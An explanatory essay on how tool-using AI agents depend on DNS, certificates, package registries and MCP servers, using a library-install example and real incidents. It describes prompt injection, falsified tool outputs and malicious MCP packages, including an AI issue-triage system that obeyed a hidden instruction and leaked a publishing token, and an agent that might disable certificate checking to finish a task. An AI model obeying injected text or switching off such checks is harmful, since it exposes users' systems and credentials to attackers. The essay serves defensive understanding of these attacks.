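# Trusting the infrastructure beneath tool-using AI agents

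## What an agent relies on when it calls a tool

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on their own computers, counts software as an agent if it reaches a language model, turns the model's output into actions in a loop, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, a browser or a network service. By that definition, a commercial coding assistant and a script of a few dozen lines are both agents.

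The harness is the software around the model that executes its tool calls and passes the results back. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. An agent's security also depends on both, because the harness and the software beneath it perform nearly all the checks.

Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the MCP development kits were downloaded more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year. MCP is plainly no longer niche, though downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds also fetch the kits.

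During a task, the model learns about the outside world only from what its tools return, mostly text and sometimes images. Whether that text is genuine depends on older systems that the model does not observe. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a network address. The TLS protocol encrypts a connection and checks the identity of the server at the other end. Package registries such as npm and PyPI store software components that people install by name. The agent also relies on endpoints (the addresses at which online services answer requests) and on any services between it and those endpoints.

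### From request to answer

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find which release of a library fixes a security flaw announced last week, install it, and report back. The correct release is 4.2.1.

The model starts by writing a tool call, a short structured message with the name of a tool and its arguments. Here the tool fetches web pages, and the argument is the address of the library's security notices. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a request, and other software runs the operation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a call, the application runs it, the application sends back the output, and the model either answers or makes another call.

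The harness passes the web address to a networking library. The library looks up the server's network address through DNS and opens a connection, and the server presents a certificate, a signed document that ties a cryptographic key to the domain name. If the certificate passes the library's checks, the library sends the request and receives the page. The harness may strip the formatting and shorten the text before the model reads it. That text includes the statement that 4.2.1 fixes the flaw.

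So the model writes a second call, to install 4.2.1. The package installer connects to the registry, again relying on DNS and TLS. It downloads the file, compares the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) with the one it expects, and unpacks it. The installer's log is added to the model's context, the text available to the model when it writes. The model then writes to the developer that 4.2.1 is installed and the flaw is fixed.

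| Step | Usual check | Component that makes it | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool exists and the arguments have the right form | The model provider's software, the harness or the tool | An error message if the call is malformed |
| Permission | The call fits the user's rules, or a person approves it | Harness | A refusal, or nothing |
| DNS lookup | The reply matches the question; its signature is valid, where the domain uses signatures and the resolver checks them | Resolver, the software that looks names up | Nothing |
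| TLS connection | The certificate covers the name, is in date, and leads back to an authority the machine trusts | Networking library | Nothing on success, error text on failure |
| Answer from the endpoint | The status code and sometimes the shape of the data | Harness or MCP client | The text of the answer |
| Package download | The file matches the hash that the registry, or the project's own saved list, gives for it | Package installer | The installer's log |
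| Return to the model | The result carries the identifier of a call that the model made | The model provider's software | The text and an error flag |

The last row sets the limit on what a model can know. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives a tool result three parts: the identifier of the call, the content, and an error flag. The identifier matches the result to its call but doesn't show which machine produced the result. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification allows more, including structured data and notes on a result's audience, priority and modification date. But those notes also come from the server, and none of them records a certificate check.

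When a connection fails, the model can receive a line of error text with the error flag set. But a successful result doesn't show whether the server's certificate was checked. If a developer has turned off certificate checking to stop a recurring error, the model receives the same kind of text as before. Adding "certificate valid" to each result would not help much by itself, since a fake page can contain the same words. The harness would have to record the check separately from anything the server sent.

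Developers see even less when Anthropic runs a tool on its own machines, as it does with web search and some others. One request can set off several searches before the developer's application receives anything. The application does get a record of what ran and what came back, but it doesn't make the lookups or connections itself. In other designs, the model writes a program that calls the tools, and only the program's output enters the model's context, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*. This filtering can improve accuracy. When Claude Opus 4.6 could filter its own tool outputs, its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. But the program may also filter out an oddity in the raw page that might have raised doubts.

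Canale and Soulis note that agents often start local MCP servers through package launchers, programs that can download and run a package in one step, and that these servers run with the permissions of the user's account. An agent that starts a server this way may have relied on a package registry before its first tool call.

### Authenticity, integrity and truth

When people call a result "trustworthy", they can easily confuse three properties: authenticity, integrity and truth. Authenticity concerns who sent the result, which here means that the notice came from the library's own project. Integrity means that nobody altered it on the way. Truth means that what it says is correct, so release 4.2.1 does fix the flaw.

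TLS supports the first two between the client and the server that holds the certificate. A matching hash shows that the installer received the file somebody listed. Neither shows that a statement is true. Suppose the maintainers announce in good faith that 4.2.1 fixes the flaw, but their repair misses a case. The notice is authentic and arrives intact, but it is wrong, and an agent that acts on it installs a vulnerable release even though every check in the table passed. In December 2021, for example, the maintainers of Log4j, a logging library for Java, released version 2.15.0 to fix a severe flaw, found within days that the fix was incomplete in some configurations, and followed it with 2.16.0.

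A stranger's copy of the notice may also be correct, in which case an agent that reads it gets the right release even though it had no good reason to trust the copy.

Checking a result's form does not show that the result is true. MCP lets a server declare a schema, a description of how its data will be structured, and recommends that clients validate results against it. The specification's example is a weather tool that must return a temperature, a description of conditions and the humidity. A temperature that is wrong by twenty degrees would still pass validation, because the schema only requires a number.

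The developer also relies on the agent's own report of what the tool returned. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) separates what a user takes on trust when an agent says there are three emails from Alice about a deadline: that the agent called the email service, that the service returned three results, that "about the deadline" describes them fairly, and that the agent did not make something up to seem helpful. Any of these can fail while the others hold. Anthropic's guide to evaluations similarly distinguishes a flight-booking agent's announcement of a booking from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the library example, the outcome is the code now on the developer's disk, and "4.2.1 is installed" is only a description of it.

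### Falsified outputs and prompt injection

A falsified output is a tool output that someone other than the intended source has altered or invented, or that the source sends after an attacker has compromised it. The incomplete repair described above is not one, because the maintainers made an honest mistake. Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. Anthropic calls prompt injection *indirect* when the user is trustworthy and the hostile instructions are in third-party material such as web pages, emails or tool results.

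The library example can go wrong in either way. With prompt injection, the page of security notices contains an instruction for the agent to send the developer's files to a stranger. With a falsified output, the page lists release 4.1.9 as the fix, when 4.1.9 is one of the vulnerable releases. The falsified page contains no instructions, and the agent does exactly what the developer asked but gets a bad result. The two can also occur together, and an injection can arrive in an authentic page that nobody altered in transit, for example in a visitor's comment.

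This matters because much of the work on agent security targets instructions. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, Claude's training leads it to treat instructions inside tool results as potentially untrusted. A false version number contains no instruction for that training to catch, though a model might still doubt the number for other reasons. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that every action should trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, and that data should pass from one tool to another only in permitted ways. Installing 4.1.9 appears to satisfy both rules, because the developer asked for an installation and the agent was supposed to take the version number from the security notice. The same paper calls this gap judgment manipulation, in which hostile content steers an agent's reasoning without an explicit instruction.

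Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, model the adversary as a "Man-in-the-Tool", someone who can change what tools return but has no access to the model or its prompt. Besides falsified outputs, their category includes misleading pages pushed up the search rankings, which may really come from their stated authors. It also includes attacks that can do harm without making the agent believe anything false. In some of their tests, the researchers planted fake papers whose references led in circles, and agents used up their allotted steps following them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, made a similar distinction after a reader objected to the label "prompt injection" for an exploit against a coding agent. Willison agreed that the model had followed no malicious instruction and that "confused environment attack" was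 the better description.

Picking the right tool does not remove the problem. *Trust No Tool* (2026) builds a benchmark around feedback from a tool that the agent has already selected. Some defences also do not cover the delivery path. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which guards against prompt injection, assumes that all retrieved content arrives without tampering and excludes forged DNS answers and network interception from its scope. That is a reasonable limit for a paper, but a developer who adopts such a defence still needs something else to protect the path.

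### What differs from ordinary software

Ordinary programs depend on the same names, certificates and registries, and a false answer can harm them too. A conventional update script that reads a version number from a compromised server will install the wrong version, just as an agent would. But a false answer can influence more of what an agent does.

A script that installs a library looks for one field on a page and ignores the rest, so a false value in that field can change little besides which version the script installs. An agent reads the whole page. OpenAI tells developers that a tool's result is typically a string in whatever format they like, and that the model "will interpret that string as needed". A paragraph claiming that the library has moved to a new location, or that a failing test is harmless, may therefore change the agent's plan, though the script would ignore it.

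The agent then chooses its next action based on what it has read, so an early error can affect every later step. According to Anthropic's evaluation guide, mistakes in such runs can propagate and compound. Agents also increasingly use tools that change something in the world rather than only read it. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which such tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

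Often nobody reads a tool's result before the model acts on it. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a software kit that runs tools automatically when the model calls them, and tells developers who want human approval to write the loop themselves. The MCP specification says a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, which in technical standards is a strong recommendation but not a requirement. Approval also comes at an awkward moment for catching a wrong result. The person sees an ordinary-looking request to install 4.1.9 and would have to know already that it is the wrong release.

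Unlike a script, an agent can notice that an answer seems odd and look for a second opinion. Zhan and colleagues assume in their formal model that an agent has no independent channel to check against. That assumption is too strong for an agent with open web access, which could compare the project's notice with a public vulnerability database. How far the comparison helps depends on where the falsehood entered. A second website can provide a check on a false page, but the second request goes through the same harness and usually relies on the same resolver and list of trusted authorities. Whoever controls one of those may be able to falsify both answers.

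## Domain names and certificates

In the library example, both of the agent's tool calls relied on DNS to find the right machine and on TLS to confirm its identity. An attacker who wants the agent to read that 4.1.9 is the fixed release has to get past both systems, or past one of the organisations that run them.

### How a lookup works

The networking library passes the name to the operating system, which may still have the address from an earlier lookup. If not, the operating system sends the name to a resolver, which may belong to the developer's employer, an internet provider, a hotel or a public service. Local networks usually assign a resolver when a laptop joins, and most people never change it.

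Suppose the library's site has a name ending in .org. A resolver with nothing stored first queries a root server, which lists the servers for .org. The .org servers list the servers that hold the project's records, and those return the site's address. The resolver sends the address to the laptop and keeps a copy for a period that the project sets, often minutes or hours. If a resolver stores a false answer, that answer can therefore reach everyone who uses the resolver until the copy expires.

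The .org servers have the right entry because the project bought its name through a registrar, a company that sells domain names and passes changes on to the organisation running .org. Anyone who can log in to the project's registrar account can redirect the name for the whole internet.

### How lookups go wrong

DNS dates from the 1980s, and its ordinary messages carry no signature. A resolver accepts a reply that matches its question and a few numbers it picked at random. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that attackers could guess those numbers far more easily than people had assumed, and so plant false records in a resolver's cache. Software makers jointly released a fix that made guessing much harder. Researchers have since found ways to weaken that protection, so forging an answer is difficult but still possible.

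An attacker with a stolen registrar account can change a domain's official records, so they don't need to forge anything. In 2019 Talos, Cisco's security research arm, described a campaign it named Sea Turtle, which compromised at least 40 organisations in 13 countries. The attackers broke into registrars and other DNS companies, pointed their victims' domain names at servers they controlled, and collected passwords there.

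Other attackers work close to the victim, such as on hotel Wi-Fi. *Hotel Wi-Fi Routers Compromised to Steal Corporate Login Credentials* (Palmer, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the security company ReliaQuest had found widespread DNS poisoning, the planting of false answers to domain name lookups, at hotels and conference venues. In August, *Microsoft warns hackers are targeting hotel Wi-Fi networks* (ABC News, 2026) reported Microsoft's warning that Russian hackers were targeting such networks. By October, the group known as Midnight Blizzard was abusing hotel login pages to deliver malware and steal credentials, according to *Midnight Blizzard Hotel Wi-Fi Attack Targets Travelers* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026). The security company Kaspersky described a similar attack in 2014, in which a group offered hotel guests updates to familiar programs that installed spyware instead.

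These attackers wanted people's passwords and access to their employers. The danger to agents is an inference from shared equipment. It applies to a coding agent on a developer's laptop, which uses whatever network the laptop has joined, but not to an agent in a data centre, which never connects through the hotel's router. Malware would also be worse for an agent than a false DNS answer, because with enough access to the laptop it could alter the harness itself.

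DNSSEC is an extension that adds signatures to DNS so that resolvers can detect forged records. A domain's owner signs its records, the operator of the parent domain vouches for the owner's key, and the chain continues up to a root key that checking resolvers already hold. But someone who breaks into the owner's registrar account can replace the keys along with the addresses. And since the resolver usually does the checking, DNSSEC doesn't protect a laptop that accepts whatever its resolver returns if a hotel router answers in the resolver's place.

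Many domains also remain unsigned. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, recalls that the US government published guidance and ran a pilot, then gave its agencies until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC. Nearly seventeen years later, the government's scans still find unsigned federal domains.

### Domains that change hands

A project that stops paying for its domain loses it, and anyone can then register the name. Visitors to the old address will reach the new owner's server. The new owner doesn't need to forge any DNS records and can get a valid certificate for the server. Anyone can also register a name that appears in documentation but never had an owner.

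The consequences can spread beyond the website, because other systems treat control of a domain as proof of identity. Maven Central, a public store of Java software, lets a publisher who proves control of example.com publish packages under the prefix com.example. It checks control only once, and the account keeps the right to publish after the publisher loses the domain.

Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, call such leftover rights zombies and try to count them. Registries don't publish full registration histories, so the researchers reconstructed them from current registration records, daily lists of active domains and their own daily DNS scans. They took a gap of 80 days or more as strong evidence that a registration had ended. The method misses domains that owners sell without letting them lapse, and some that a buyer acquires as soon as they expire,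 so the true numbers are probably higher.

Researchers compared Maven Central with web certificates and with the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which offers two ways to link domain names to cryptocurrency wallets.

| System | When it checks who controls the domain | Share of links that had outlived the registration |
|---|---|---|
| Web certificates, new domains only | At issue; the certificate then expires, typically after 90 days | About 2.7% |
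| Maven Central | Once | 15% |
| ENS, link stored on the blockchain | Once | 24% |
| ENS, link stored in DNS | At every use | None, by design |

On Maven Central, 4,842 of 31,853 prefixes were zombies, and the typical one had been a zombie for three and a half years. The date the domain was lost is known for 4,053 of them. Somebody published new versions after that date under 547 of these prefixes, and under 214 the publishing continued even after the domain had been registered again.

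Those 214 cases may not be attacks, since a maintainer who forgot to renew a domain and kept releasing good code would look the same in the data. Valapu and colleagues note that confirming an attack would require comparing signing keys and package contents. A domain that changes hands is still a risk, because the old owner can keep publishing under it and the new owner can claim the prefix and issue updates that appear to continue a trusted package. Maven Central reviews takeover claims by hand. Its operator, Sonatype, said in 2024 that it had disabled accounts tied to expired domains, but the study found zombie prefixes with new releases as late as 2026.

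Certificates can also outlast a domain's registration, though for a shorter time. Of 52.2 million certificates for newly registered domains, the researchers found 675,000 that were still valid after the registration had ended. Certificate authorities had cancelled only 4.3% of them early. In about 7,300 cases, a server kept presenting the old certificate after someone had registered the name again, typically for another 49 days. Whoever holds such a certificate could impersonate the new owner, but would still have to direct visitors to the wrong server. The sample is also biased towards such cases, because new domains are unusually likely to disappear within weeks.

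Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce this window. The industry's maximum lifetime will fall to 47 days in March 2029, and Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, already offers certificates that last six days.

### What the certificate check catches

When the networking library connects, the server sends its certificate and signs part of the exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. The library then checks whether to trust the certificate. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes how a browser does this, and other software works in much the same way. A certificate authority signs the site's certificate with the key of an intermediate certificate. The intermediate certificate is signed with the key of a root certificate, which came with the browser or the operating system. The software follows the signatures upward until it reaches a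 root it trusts, and rejects the certificate if it can't reach one.

A forged address normally leads to a machine that has no valid certificate for the name, so the connection ends before the false page can reach the agent.

In April 2018, attackers diverted traffic meant for Amazon's DNS service and sent users of MyEtherWallet, a cryptocurrency site, to a copy of the site. No trusted authority had signed the copy's certificate, so browsers displayed a warning. Users who clicked past it had about $150,000 stolen in total.

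The certificate check covers only the domain name in the address, so an agent that follows a link to a lookalike domain will find a valid certificate for that domain.

### Why the protection is partly circular

A certificate authority must confirm that an applicant controls a domain before it signs a certificate for it. This check is usually automatic. The authority picks a random value, the applicant places it on the domain's website or in its DNS records, and the authority checks that it is there. According to Valapu and colleagues, 95% of the certificates in the public record were issued this way.

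The authority's test relies on DNS to find the domain and on internet routing to reach it. Someone who controls either one for a few minutes can pass the test and receive a genuine certificate. The operators of Sea Turtle got certificates this way for domains they had hijacked, so the certificates would not have triggered warnings in their victims' browsers.

Attackers also used false routing information to obtain a certificate in the KLAYswap theft of February 2022. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and mostly accept these announcements without checking them. The attackers announced a false route to addresses belonging to Kakao, a South Korean internet company. This sent Kakao's traffic to their own machine, which allowed them to obtain a valid certificate for one of Kakao's domain names. The website of KLAYswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, loaded a small program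 from that domain whenever a customer opened the page. The attackers supplied an altered version, and customers lost about 2.2 billion won, then roughly $1.9 million.

DNS returned correct answers throughout, and the attackers did not need to break into KLAYswap's own servers. Of the attacks described here, this one is closest to what an agent faces, because software fetched material from a third party and checked the certificate, but the material was still false.

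Certificate authorities now repeat the test from several places on the internet. Let's Encrypt began doing this in 2020, and since September 2025 industry rules have required every publicly trusted authority to do it and to refuse the certificate if too few of the remote checks agree. A false route often spreads to only part of the internet, so a check from another continent may still reach the real server. Repeating the test helps much less against a stolen registrar account, because every location finds the same false record.

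Since March 2026, certificate authorities must also verify a domain's DNSSEC signatures, if it has them, during the test. This makes forged DNS answers harder to use, but it would not have protected KLAYswap's customers.

### When the authority itself fails

These improvements don't help if an attacker breaks into the certificate authority itself. In the summer of 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one that covered Google's services. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had connected to servers using the Google certificate. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

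Key pinning exposed the attack. Pinning means that software accepts only particular keys for a domain name, whatever the certificate authorities have signed. Google had built pins for its own sites into Chrome, and in late August a user in Iran posted on a Google help forum about an unexpected warning from the browser. DigiNotar had noticed the break-in weeks earlier but not told the public.

Pinning gives strong protection but breaks easily. If a site loses its key or changes certificate authority without warning, pinned software can no longer connect to it. Chrome dropped support for pins set by ordinary websites partly for this reason. Pinning still suits an agent that connects to a few known services, such as a company's own MCP server, as long as the same people control both ends and can update them together. It can't protect an agent that browses the open web, because nobody can list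 the right keys in advance.

The DigiNotar affair also gave momentum to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs whose entries can't be removed once added. The major browsers now reject a certificate from a public authority unless it comes with proof that a log has recorded it. An attacker can still obtain a false certificate, but the domain's real owner can see it in the logs.

Certificate logs help, however, only if the owner of a name or address checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority named Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the logs throughout, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after someone reported them on a public mailing list. It admitted that its monitoring should have caught them. Fina said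 the certificates were issued for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

Even so, the mistake put DNS, the layer beneath certificates, at risk. Many machines encrypt their DNS lookups to the resolver at 1.1.1.1 and rely on a certificate to confirm that they have reached it. Someone who held a false certificate and controlled the network in between could have posed as the resolver and returned any answers they liked. The risk to a machine depended on which list of trusted authorities it used. Microsoft's list included Fina, but Google's, Apple's and Mozilla's did not.

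### Software that checks less than a browser

Many of these protections are built into browsers, but an agent's harness usually connects through a general networking library. A case from October 2026 shows the difference. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public notice about the incident, explains that the certificate authority eMudhra had generated the private keys of eight intermediate certificates incorrectly. Since April 2025, anyone could have recovered the keys from the certificates. With any one of these keys, an attacker could have impersonated any website.

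The researcher who discovered this, identified only as Wayne, reported it on 17 October. Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates that day, and Apple and Microsoft blocked them within the next three days. Google's security team explained in *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) that Chrome received the block without an update or a restart.

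The preceding eighteen months are more worrying. The logs held no entries for these intermediates, so browsers that require logging could not have accepted a forged certificate. But many other programs don't require it, and many don't receive notices of cancelled certificates either, so they had to wait for a software update. The logs also don't show whether anyone attacked these programs, since an attacker would have had no reason to log the certificate. An agent whose harness used a library that didn't require logging would have accepted a forged page as real.

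Some software does not check certificates at all. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev et al., 2012) tested programs other than browsers and found broken certificate checking in many, including payment software from Amazon and PayPal. Often the developers had misunderstood the settings of the library they were using. Defaults have since improved. Python's standard library, for example, began checking certificates on web connections by default in late 2014. The remaining failures are mostly deliberate, with someone switching the check off to get past an error. An agent with a command line could do this too, since it can usually change the setting and the error keeps it from finishing its task.

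Company networks produce many of these errors for legitimate reasons. A decrypting proxy opens employees' encrypted connections to the internet, scans the contents for malware or leaked data, and encrypts them again. For this to work, the company adds its own root certificate to its machines, and the proxy creates a certificate for each site on demand. Browsers accept these certificates and exempt them from pinning and transparency rules. A tool that carries its own list of authorities rejects them, so each connection fails until somebody adds the company's root to the tool's list or turns off certificate checking, which is less safe.

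Durumeric and colleagues estimated in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017) that intermediaries, including antivirus programs on the user's machine, decrypted 4% to 11% of the HTTPS connections measured. Many of these products also connected to the website less securely than the browser would have. An agent behind a company proxy that intercepts traffic reads text the proxy has decrypted and could have changed. This is not a concern while the proxy works as intended, but an intruder who controls it can rewrite almost any tool output that crosses the network.

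The agent could inspect the certificate if its tools allow it, and would at least see the company named as the issuer. But its judgement would be a weak substitute for the library's check, and at least one model has misread genuine certificate authorities.

### What MCP requires

In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) catalogue 38 threats to systems built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for agents. They write that the protocol has "no mandatory cryptographic server identity" and that trust in a server rests only on its web address or its location on disk.

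When the harness starts a local server on the same machine, the two communicate directly, without TLS, so there is no certificate to check.

A remote server with an https address has a cryptographic identity, because the client's networking library checks the server's certificate by default, whether or not MCP requires the check. The November 2025 edition of the MCP specification made authorisation (the procedure by which a client gains access to a protected server) optional, but implementations that used it had to encrypt connections to the login service. That edition also adopted the rules of OAuth 2.1, a general standard for such logins, which require clients to check certificates. These rules did not apply to servers that needed no login. MCP's security rules have changed between editions, so a developer needs to check the edition that a given client follows.

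Shen and colleagues make a stronger case about the limits of certificates. A certificate ties a server to a domain name, but it does not identify who wrote the tool or show whether the tool still behaves as it did when the developer first approved it. The remedies Shen and colleagues propose, such as signed tool descriptions, address that gap, which better certificate checking would not close.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

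In every case so far, the signatures worked as designed, and the attackers bypassed them or exploited someone's mistake. But on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet.

The companies did not name any algorithms in the announcement and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. But both companies are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

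In a notice on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had already told operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The NSA called the discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, a significant threat in the notice, which is reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Three US agencies said in a companion statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Researchers expect the attacks to improve, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

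Some headlines confused the NSA's warning with papers that Anthropic had published days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Mattke (2026) explains in *AI Didn't Break Post-Quantum Crypto. The NSA Is Worried About Something Else* that the attack in the lattice papers would take more operations than any computer could ever perform, and that the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning are a different discovery.

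Observers have to infer which algorithms are weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the algorithms the NSA wants operators to look for with those it still accepts as a stopgap. Valsorda, an engineer who maintains widely used cryptographic software, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. These curves include P-256, one of the most common kinds of key on the web. Hurst was more doubtful at first, because the NSA had preferred larger keys for years and would have listed them even without a new attack.

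Google then gave Valsorda's reading some support. Its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Hurst, who founded Google's own certificate authority, counted 340 affected authority certificates belonging to eight companies, and found that about 23% of all unexpired web certificates depend on them. The largest share comes from Google's authority. Hurst took the company's willingness to accept that disruption as evidence for Valsorda's view, but noted that nobody has said what the discovery is.

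Hurst points out that if forging signatures on such keys became practical, an attacker could impersonate a server or sign a software update without waiting for a quantum computer. The attacker would not need to deceive or break into a certificate authority. Certificate Transparency would also be a weaker safeguard, because most logs sign their proofs with P-256 keys too. The attacker would still have to direct the agent's connection to the wrong machine, through a false DNS answer, a false route or a compromised local network.

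Even if every honest website gets a certificate from a new authority, an attacker can still forge one under the key of an old, vulnerable authority, and any program that still trusts that authority will accept it. As Valsorda notes, authentication is safe only when no vulnerable authority is left on a program's list of trusted authorities. Chrome will remove these authorities by its deadline, but a harness that relies on a different list will keep accepting them until someone updates that list or the library that reads it.

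## Package registries and tool catalogues

The networking library that checks certificates is a package that somebody installed, and the harness and its tools usually are too. In the library example, the agent's second tool call adds another package to the developer's machine. All of this code comes from package registries, most of which let anyone publish under a name that nobody has taken.

### From a name to running code

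When the agent asks for a library, the package installer looks the name up in the registry and gets a list of released versions. The agent in the example asks for exactly 4.2.1. If the agent doesn't give a version number, the installer normally takes the newest release, or the newest that fits a range written in the project's files. It then reads the package's list of dependencies, the other packages that package needs, and repeats the process for each. A project that names ten packages can end up with several hundred, most of them written by people the developer has never heard of.

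Many projects keep a lock file, a list of exact package versions and hashes from an earlier installation. An installer that follows the list will reject a package file that has changed, and won't install a malicious release that came out later. But if somebody updates the lock file while a malicious release is current, the lock file records that release's hash, and the check passes from then on.

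A package's code may run sooner than people expect. The blog getcommit.dev describes a campaign named TrapDoor that put malicious packages on three registries at once. The 21 packages on npm ran their code during installation. The seven on PyPI ran theirs when a program first loaded them, and the six on crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, ran theirs during compilation. A developer who installs an npm package to read its code may therefore run malicious code before reading it.

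Local MCP servers are often installed in the same way. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The user copies a few lines of settings from the server's web page into the agent application, which then downloads the server and starts it at every launch without asking again. Some settings also fetch the newest version each time, so a server that the user read and approved in March may be running different code in June.

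### Code behind the network checks

Suppose the developer's agent reads the security notices through an MCP server. The server looks up the library's site, checks the certificate and receives the genuine page. If somebody has tampered with the server's code, the server can still replace 4.2.1 with 4.1.9 before it passes the text to the model, even though every network check passed.

Zhao and colleagues note that in common setups neither the model nor the application around it can see what a tool's code does. For example, an investment tool could return sound analysis for a while and then urge the user to buy a particular stock. They also built test servers for the kinds of attack they had identified. One server returned harmful text as a tool's output, and it succeeded in all 15 trials with each of ten combinations of application and model because the applications passed the text along unfiltered.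 The models are from 2025 or earlier. The researchers wrote the server themselves, so the result demonstrates a weakness but doesn't measure how often attackers use it.

In most documented cases, attackers who got code into this position used it to steal. OSV's *MAL-2026-3648* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, describes three npm packages that installed a credential-stealing program, which ran each time Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started up in the affected project. With the same access, the program could have altered files the agent was about to read.

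A package that the security company ReversingLabs has tracked since October 2025 comes closer to falsifying output. Its functions supposedly encode data and validate hashes, but they send any secrets they find to the attackers. An autonomous cryptocurrency trading agent used the package, and the leaked credentials gave the attackers access to the wallets of the agent's user. Any program that relied on the package to validate a hash would have received a worthless answer. But the harm ReversingLabs describes came from the stolen credentials, not from the agent acting on a false result.

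### An impostor under a trusted name

Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, published an official MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 an unrelated developer copied the code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. A later version added a single line of code that secretly sent the developer a copy of every email the server handled. The security company Koi discovered the change and called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

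Koi reported that the package had 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News, a security news site, reported 1,643 in total. Together, the figures suggest that the package was public for little more than a week. Koi described it as having worked flawlessly for fifteen versions and become part of developers' daily routine, which suggests longer use. According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, so all the clean versions were released within about two days.

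The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi assumed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, and estimated from this that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied a day. It described this as a guess. Automated systems account for some of the downloads, as they do for the MCP development kits.

The server stole data by adding an extra recipient to the emails it sent. Its confirmations to the agent that messages had been sent were accurate but omitted that recipient. The network checks could not help, because npm supplied exactly the file that the developer had published. To catch the problem, someone would have had to notice that Postmark had never published a package on npm. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but deleting a package from npm does not remove copies that have already been downloaded.

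### A genuine package, compromised

Users can install malware even when they choose the right package name and publisher. In November 2025, a self-spreading program, or worm, called Sha1-Hulud infected the npm package for Postman's MCP server. Postman makes software for testing online services and has no connection with Postmark. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three malicious versions, 2.4.10 to 2.4.12.

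According to OSV, the worm steals tokens and credentials and publishes them on GitHub. It then spreads to other packages the victim can publish, and it may also destroy the files in the user's home directory. The record doesn't mention falsified tool outputs. Anyone whose settings always fetched the newest version would have installed the worm. A lock file from before the infection would have prevented this.

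LiteLLM suffered a similar attack in March 2026. It is a Python library that lets programs call many companies' models through one interface, and it can also run as a router between agents and those companies. Attackers published two malicious releases on PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, under the project's own name. Both collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials. In 1.82.8, the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. The maintainers linked the breach to Trivy, a security scanner in their build process that attackers had compromised earlier.

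The LiteLLM compromise was also credential theft. It is still worrying because LiteLLM handles both prompts and replies, and altered code there could rewrite either. Signing and trusted publishing, which tie a release to the project's build system, make a stolen publishing password less useful but do not stop an attacker who controls the build.

LWN (2026), a news site about free software, described another case, in which the compromised package was itself an agent. A malicious release of Cline, a coding agent, was available for eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. It installed OpenClaw, a separate agent with full access to the system, without the user's consent. That access would have made theft or falsified output possible, though the release itself did neither. The attacker had obtained Cline's npm publishing token through prompt injection, by hiding an instruction in the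 title of a GitHub issue. An AI system that sorted incoming issues read the instruction and followed it.

### Names that nobody owns

As with domains, genuine documentation sometimes names a package that nobody has registered, and whoever registers it first can supply code to everyone who follows the instructions.

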